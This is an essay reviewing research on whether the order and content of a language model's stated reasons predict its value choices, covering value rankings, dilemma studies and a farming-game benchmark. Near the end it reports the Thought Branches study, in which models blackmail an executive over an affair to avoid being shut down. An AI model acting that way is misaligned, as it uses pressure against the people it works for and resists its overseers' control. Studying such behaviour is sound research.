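$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

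Suppose nutrition beats cost in three conflicts out of four, and cost beats animal welfare in three out of four. If we set welfare's strength at 0, cost has a strength of 1.10 and nutrition 2.20. The formula predicts that nutrition will beat welfare nine times out of ten. If nutrition wins only half of those conflicts, a single scale of strengths doesn't describe the model's choices.

The same rule can describe both the order in which considerations are listed and the choices between them. In the earlier free-listing example, a person named considerations one at a time, each with probability proportional to its strength. When only two considerations are left, that rule is the Bradley–Terry model, with $e^{\theta}$ as the strength. A researcher could therefore estimate one set of strengths from the order of a language model's lists and another from its choices, then check whether they match.

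In a post on the forum LessWrong, a researcher writing as Tim fitted the Bradley–Terry model to data that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. Zhang's team had asked various language models 43,960 questions, each of which set two of 3,302 values against each other. Tim estimated each value's strength from 90 percent of the questions and used the strengths to predict which value each model would choose in the rest, where guessing would be right half the time. The predictions were right 88.1 percent of the time for xAI's Grok-4 but only 62.4 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini, so a single ranking of values describes some models' choices much better than others'.

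A ranking also doesn't show how much stronger one consideration is than another. In GPT-4.1-mini's ranking, "dramatic craft" was 6th and "narrative restraint" 568th, yet their strengths differed by only 1.73, which implies that restraint would still win about 15 percent of neutrally worded conflicts. In Grok-4 the difference was 7.10, implying that restraint would almost never win.

The rankings predicted behaviour in longer conversations better than chance for 20 pairs of values, especially when the two values differed widely in strength. But rewriting borderline requests to appeal to a model's highest-ranked values made no overall difference to how often the four tested models refused.

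However, the "winner" of each conflict was the value that a grader found more strongly expressed in the answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to explain how to recover deleted files for a criminal investigation, and its answer scored 2 out of 6 for "legal justice" and 0 for "experience sharing". An answer could presumably score higher on a value just by mentioning it. The rankings therefore partly measure what a model writes, which makes them a poor test of whether what it writes predicts what it does.

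The values a model favors also depend on the form of the test. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConflictScope, a program that takes a list of values, generates scenarios in which two of them conflict, and ranks the values from a model's answers. In open-ended conversations, models favored protective values such as harmlessness less than they did in multiple-choice questions, and personal values such as user autonomy more. An answer could combine the two patterns by opening with a safety warning and then recommending whatever the user wanted. Putting a detailed ranking of values in the system prompt improved the match with that ranking by 14 percent, so an operator can partly set these priorities.

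*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* reports how models' priorities shifted from questionnaires to concrete conflicts. Benevolence (concern for people close by) gained priority in all ten models, while universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and of nature) lost priority in eight. Concern for hens fits best under universalism, so a questionnaire might overstate how much it will affect choices at the shop.

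### Choices that don't form a ranking

A researcher can fit Bradley–Terry strengths even to circular choices, such as nutrition over cost, cost over animal welfare, and animal welfare over nutrition. *Do large language models rank moral values?* looked for such circles in the choices of five models. Each model read pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and chose the morally worse one in each pair. The acts described violated seven principles, including physical care, fairness and loyalty, at six levels of severity. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices.

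They tested each set against two definitions of consistency. The *weak utility model* requires a single ranking that the language model follows at least half the time for every pair, and 36 of the 60 sets satisfied it. The *general random utility model* lets the language model alternate between several rankings, and 13 sets satisfied it. If each preference in the nutrition, cost and welfare circle held 60 percent of the time, no single ranking would fit, but a mixture of rankings would.

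Only 8 sets followed one ranking at least 90 percent of the time for every pair, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

In 8 of 30 comparisons, swapping which description came first changed whether the choices fitted the weak utility model. In 5 of 30, it changed whether they fitted the general random utility model. Violations of physical care never ranked last in the original order, but they ranked last in four of the reversed sets.

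Averaging each model's choices over all severities and both orders hid the problem. Four of the five models then fitted both kinds of ranking, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last, but the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets. Average first ranks could mislead in the same way, since combining answers to many different questions might produce a tidy order of considerations that the model never follows in any one answer.

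The researchers switched reasoning off and read each choice from the probabilities of the first token, so models that reason before answering might be more consistent. The choices were also moral judgments about other people's conduct. A model could make these judgments consistently and still ignore the same considerations in its own actions, such as buying eggs for a user.

### Asking for the ranking outright

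Models give much tidier results when asked directly for their priorities. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) asked eight models to rank five moral foundations by importance. Five gave the same order: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity. Claude and Meta's Llama swapped loyalty and authority, and Google's Gemini put fairness above care.

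The researchers' table of definitions, which they used in the prompts, lists the foundations in the same order that those five models gave. If the prompts kept that order, some of the agreement may come from the models repeating the order they were shown.

The five models with identical rankings then made different choices in three dilemmas. In one, the model offers another player a share of $100, and if the player rejects the offer, both get nothing. In another, nine people need a lifeboat that holds eight. In the third, a version of the trolley problem, the model decides whether to push a person off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

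| Model | Offer to the other player | Left out of the lifeboat | Push the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $30 | Grandmother | No |
| Perplexity | $30 | Artist | No |
| Mistral | $40 | Grandmother | Declined to choose |
| DeepSeek | $40 | Artist | No |
| Grok | $50 | Grandmother | No |

As with models P and Q, the same ranking can lead to different choices. All five models put fairness second, but their offers ranged from $30 to $50. Gemini ranked fairness first and made the highest offer of the eight models, $57. Its stated reason was to make acceptance as likely as possible, so fairness may not have driven the offer. The study reports one choice per model and dilemma, so some of these differences might disappear with repeated runs.

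### Whether the first consideration lasts

A model may also drop its opening consideration before it reaches a verdict. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had three models reason about 1,200 moral scenarios in four steps. At each step, a scoring model divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks, including ones based on duties, outcomes and character.

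The leading framework changed from one step to the next 55.4 to 57.7 percent of the time, depending on the model, and only 16.4 to 17.8 percent of answers kept one framework throughout. The answers were still much steadier than chance. If the framework at each step were picked at random from the five, it would change 80 percent of the time, and fewer than 1 percent of answers would keep the same one for all four steps.

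On average, GPT-5 started and finished with duties and Llama-3.3-70B with character, while Qwen2.5-72B moved from duties to outcomes. These averages don't show whether individual answers finished on the framework they started with. Of Llama's answers, 17.7 percent never switched frameworks, and 17.2 percent switched exactly once and so finished on a different one. The rest switched two or three times and may have returned to their first framework. The share of Llama's answers that finished on their first framework could therefore be anywhere from 18 to 83 percent.

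A small change of wording can also count as a switch. At each step, the framework with the highest average received only 24 to 29 of the 100 points, so its lead was usually small. The format also mattered, as all three models favoured outcomes at the third step, where the prompt asked for "multiple perspectives". Huang, Kwak and An acknowledge that this phrase may lead models to weigh costs and benefits.

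A model may be harder to argue out of a verdict if it reasoned within one framework. When the researchers tried to change the two open models' judgments, they succeeded in 68.3 percent of attempts after consistent reasoning and 88.3 percent after reasoning that switched frameworks. They made three attempts on each of only 40 answers, so the difference is less certain than 120 attempts would suggest.

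*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared reasons with choices in more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. The researchers classified the reasons using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Reasons and choices were broadly aligned, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, such as Llama 4 Scout, gave lofty principles as reasons for choices that the researchers associate with a lower stage.

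That gap is hard to interpret, because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, and someone at any stage can argue for or against stealing a drug to save a life. The reasons also varied little, which is more telling. The two highest stages accounted for 86 percent of answers, and each model reasoned at much the same stage in all six dilemmas. If a model invokes human dignity in nearly every answer, a mention of it doesn't help predict what the model will choose in a particular dilemma.

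### Talk and costly action

A model can say that hens matter without sacrificing anything, so the best test is whether it will give something up for an animal. Two related evaluations allow a partial comparison of what models say with what they do.

ANIMA measures only what a model says in answer to 26 questions about subjects such as farming and urban planning. A language model judges each answer as a pass or fail on up to 13 ethical dimensions. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used ANIMA to test ways of training Llama 3.1 8B. A version trained on about 3,000 synthetic documents scored 77 percent, compared with 40 percent for one trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

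*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) measures models' actions by having nine of them drive tractors in a farming game. When an animal blocked the way, the game paused and the model could drive over it and lose no fuel, or go around it and usually lose 2 units. A model that hit a rock lost 10 units. Every model avoided nearly all the rocks, so they could evidently work the controls and take fuel losses into account. Models drove over the animal in anywhere from 0.4 percent of encounters (GPT-5.6 Terra) to 98.8 percent (GPT-4o mini).

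The version of Llama in the ANIMA experiments isn't among HarvestBench's nine models, so the two papers can't show whether compassionate answers predict merciful driving. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* describes a public leaderboard that tracks how leading models reason about animal welfare. Anyone could compare its scores with HarvestBench's for models that appear in both.

Four models were tested on both HarvestBench and the travel-booking test. Of the four, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at avoiding animal exploitation in its bookings and the worst at avoiding animals with the tractor. In HarvestBench, unlike in the travel requests, the model is told which animal is at stake and what it would give up by sparing it, so it doesn't have to notice the issue for itself.

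Most of the models' willingness to spare animals in HarvestBench depended on the instructions. The standard briefing told the models that the crew's score included whether they behaved as moral agents. Six reasoning models were tested with and without that criterion, and without it, all six drove over the animal in at least 84 percent of encounters. Switching reasoning off while keeping the criterion raised the rate at which Claude Haiku 4.5 drove over the animal from 4.5 to 94.3 percent. Gemini drove over the animal in about 39 percent of encounters when given a short list of driving instructions, and in 4 percent without the list.

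A model can raise a consideration in its reasoning and still act against it. Without the moral criterion, DeepSeek V3.1 raised the possibility that it was "supposed to avoid animals", noted that there was no penalty, and drove over the pig. With the criterion, Gemini wrote that it would treat the livestock "with respect as a moral agent would", but still drove over 38.7 percent of the animals it met.

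In one matched pair, Haiku's opening words and its choice changed together. With the moral criterion, its quoted reasoning begins "A pig is a living creature", and it went around the pig. Without the criterion, the reasoning begins "A pig is not a rock", and it went over the pig. But the briefing also differed, and that could have changed both the opening and the choice. Testing whether the opening itself affects the choice would require changing the opening while keeping the briefing the same.

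### Rearranging a half-written answer

For the lunch plan, the experiment would go like this:

1. Ask a model for a plan that gives its reasons first and then picks either outdoor eggs or cheaper ones. Collect 200 plans and record the order of considerations and the choice.
2. Cut each plan off just before the choice.
3. Make edited copies. In one, the first consideration moves to the end. In others, it disappears, or neutral text of the same length or a different consideration takes its place.
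4. Have the model finish every copy, and the unedited original, many times. Compare how often it picks the outdoor eggs.

Suppose the model mentions the hens in all 200 plans, first in 80 and last in 120. It picks outdoor eggs in 60 of the 80 (75 percent) and 48 of the 120 (40 percent). All the plans come from the same model and prompt, so apart from chance, the gap must come from differences in the text, either in where the hens are mentioned or in what is written about them.

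A researcher can separate these explanations by moving the passage about hens to the end of each of the 80 plans. If the rate stays near 75 percent, the passage's content mattered rather than its position. If the rate falls to 40 percent, position explains the gap. The order-reversal experiments with people used similar logic, but with a model, a researcher can edit its earlier words exactly and rerun the same decision hundreds of times.

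Each of the four views leads to different predictions:

| View | Comparing models | Moving welfare from first to last |
|---|---|---|
| Early means important | Models that raise welfare first pick outdoor eggs more often | The choice shifts if early reasons also shape the decision |
| Order follows the question and format | Order says little about choice once the format varies | Little change |
| Internal activity is better evidence | Activity before the first word predicts the choice better than order does | Little change if the model has already settled |
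| No single measure is enough | Order predicts choices in some situations and not others | The effect varies with the situation |

If rearranging a model's reasons did not change its choice, that would count against the idea that early considerations drive the decision, but not against the idea that they show what matters to the model. A model that cared a great deal about hens should pick the same eggs in whatever order its reasons appeared. Testing the second idea requires the comparison between models, preferably with choices that require the model to give something up. The fourth view is the hardest to refute because it allows almost any result, though it would look much weaker if order predicted choices in every situation researchers tried.

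### How close anyone has come

A literature search found no published example of this exact experiment, although someone may have run one. Several studies change what a model writes before it chooses.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studied models that act against their own moral judgment. Asking such a model to think about what was at stake before acting moved its choice back towards that judgment more than a non-moral task of the same length did. In OLMo-3, an open model, this lowered the probability of the violating choice by 0.077 (interval 0.037 to 0.117). Naming the relevant norm alone had about a third of the effect, although that estimate is imprecise (interval 0.18 to 0.64). So a bare mention can influence a choice, at least when a researcher supplies it. However, in 92 percent of runs the model reached its length limit before it finished reasoning.

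*OMIT the Action* (2026) varied what models wrote first. One prompt made the model state a moral principle before a yes-or-no decision, while another made it give a tentative answer, argue against it and then answer again. The paper suggests that an early answer in favour of doing nothing may lead the model to rationalise inaction. Samway and colleagues similarly suggest that, in their self-driving car dilemmas, models that decide first may rely more on associations from training, such as those with people's demographic traits. In both explanations, what the model writes first has some influence on its choice, but the prompts also changed how the models reasoned, so they don't show the effect of order alone.

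Editing the text directly has its own problems. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested a model that decides whether to intervene. Cutting its reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so much of the apparent effect came from disturbing the format. Keeping the first half of the original reasoning moved decisions back towards the original ones, which suggests the early content had some influence. In the lunch experiment, the version with neutral text would control for the effect of the editing itself, as the filler did here.

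Repetition can also hide the effect of an early consideration. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changing or deleting a single step rarely made a meaningful difference, because the model could recover the answer from other steps. If a plan mentions the hens again in its fourth paragraph, deleting them from the first may have no effect.

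*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), the closest study, deals with that problem. It examines a scenario in which a model discovers an executive's affair and can use it for blackmail to avoid being shut down. The researchers took from each of four models 20 reasoning traces that led to blackmail. For each sentence, they had the model rewrite the trace from that point 100 times and compared the outcomes. They also checked whether the same idea came back later, and repeated the process until it no longer did.

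Some traces included statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing these statements barely changed how often the models used blackmail, though a reader would naturally take them for the motive. The difference in outcomes was about 0.001 to 0.003 on a scale where 0 means no difference. The idea also stopped appearing after one to four rewrites. Sentences that formed a plan had more effect.

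This is good evidence that a model's stated priority can have little influence on what it does next. Macar and colleagues removed reasons but didn't reorder them, so their results don't show whether the priority would have had more influence at the top of the trace. Stated reasons do sometimes matter. When a small Qwen model screened job applicants, sentences that called a candidate overqualified made it more likely to say no.

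Their results also suggest that the model should write the edits itself. Sentences that the researchers wrote or copied from other traces had little effect on blackmail, but sentences with the same meaning that the model produced at that point had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated it. Someone who rearranged lunch plans by hand might therefore find no effect only because the new text was unlike what the model would write. It would be better to have the model regenerate its opening until it starts with cost, then let it continue.

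Another of their experiments suggests that moving a single consideration may not change the answer much. They gave a model a hint that favoured a wrong answer, then copied the resulting reasoning, one sentence at a time, into a version of the question without the hint. The chance of the wrong answer usually rose gradually as they added sentences, with no jump at the beginning or anywhere else.
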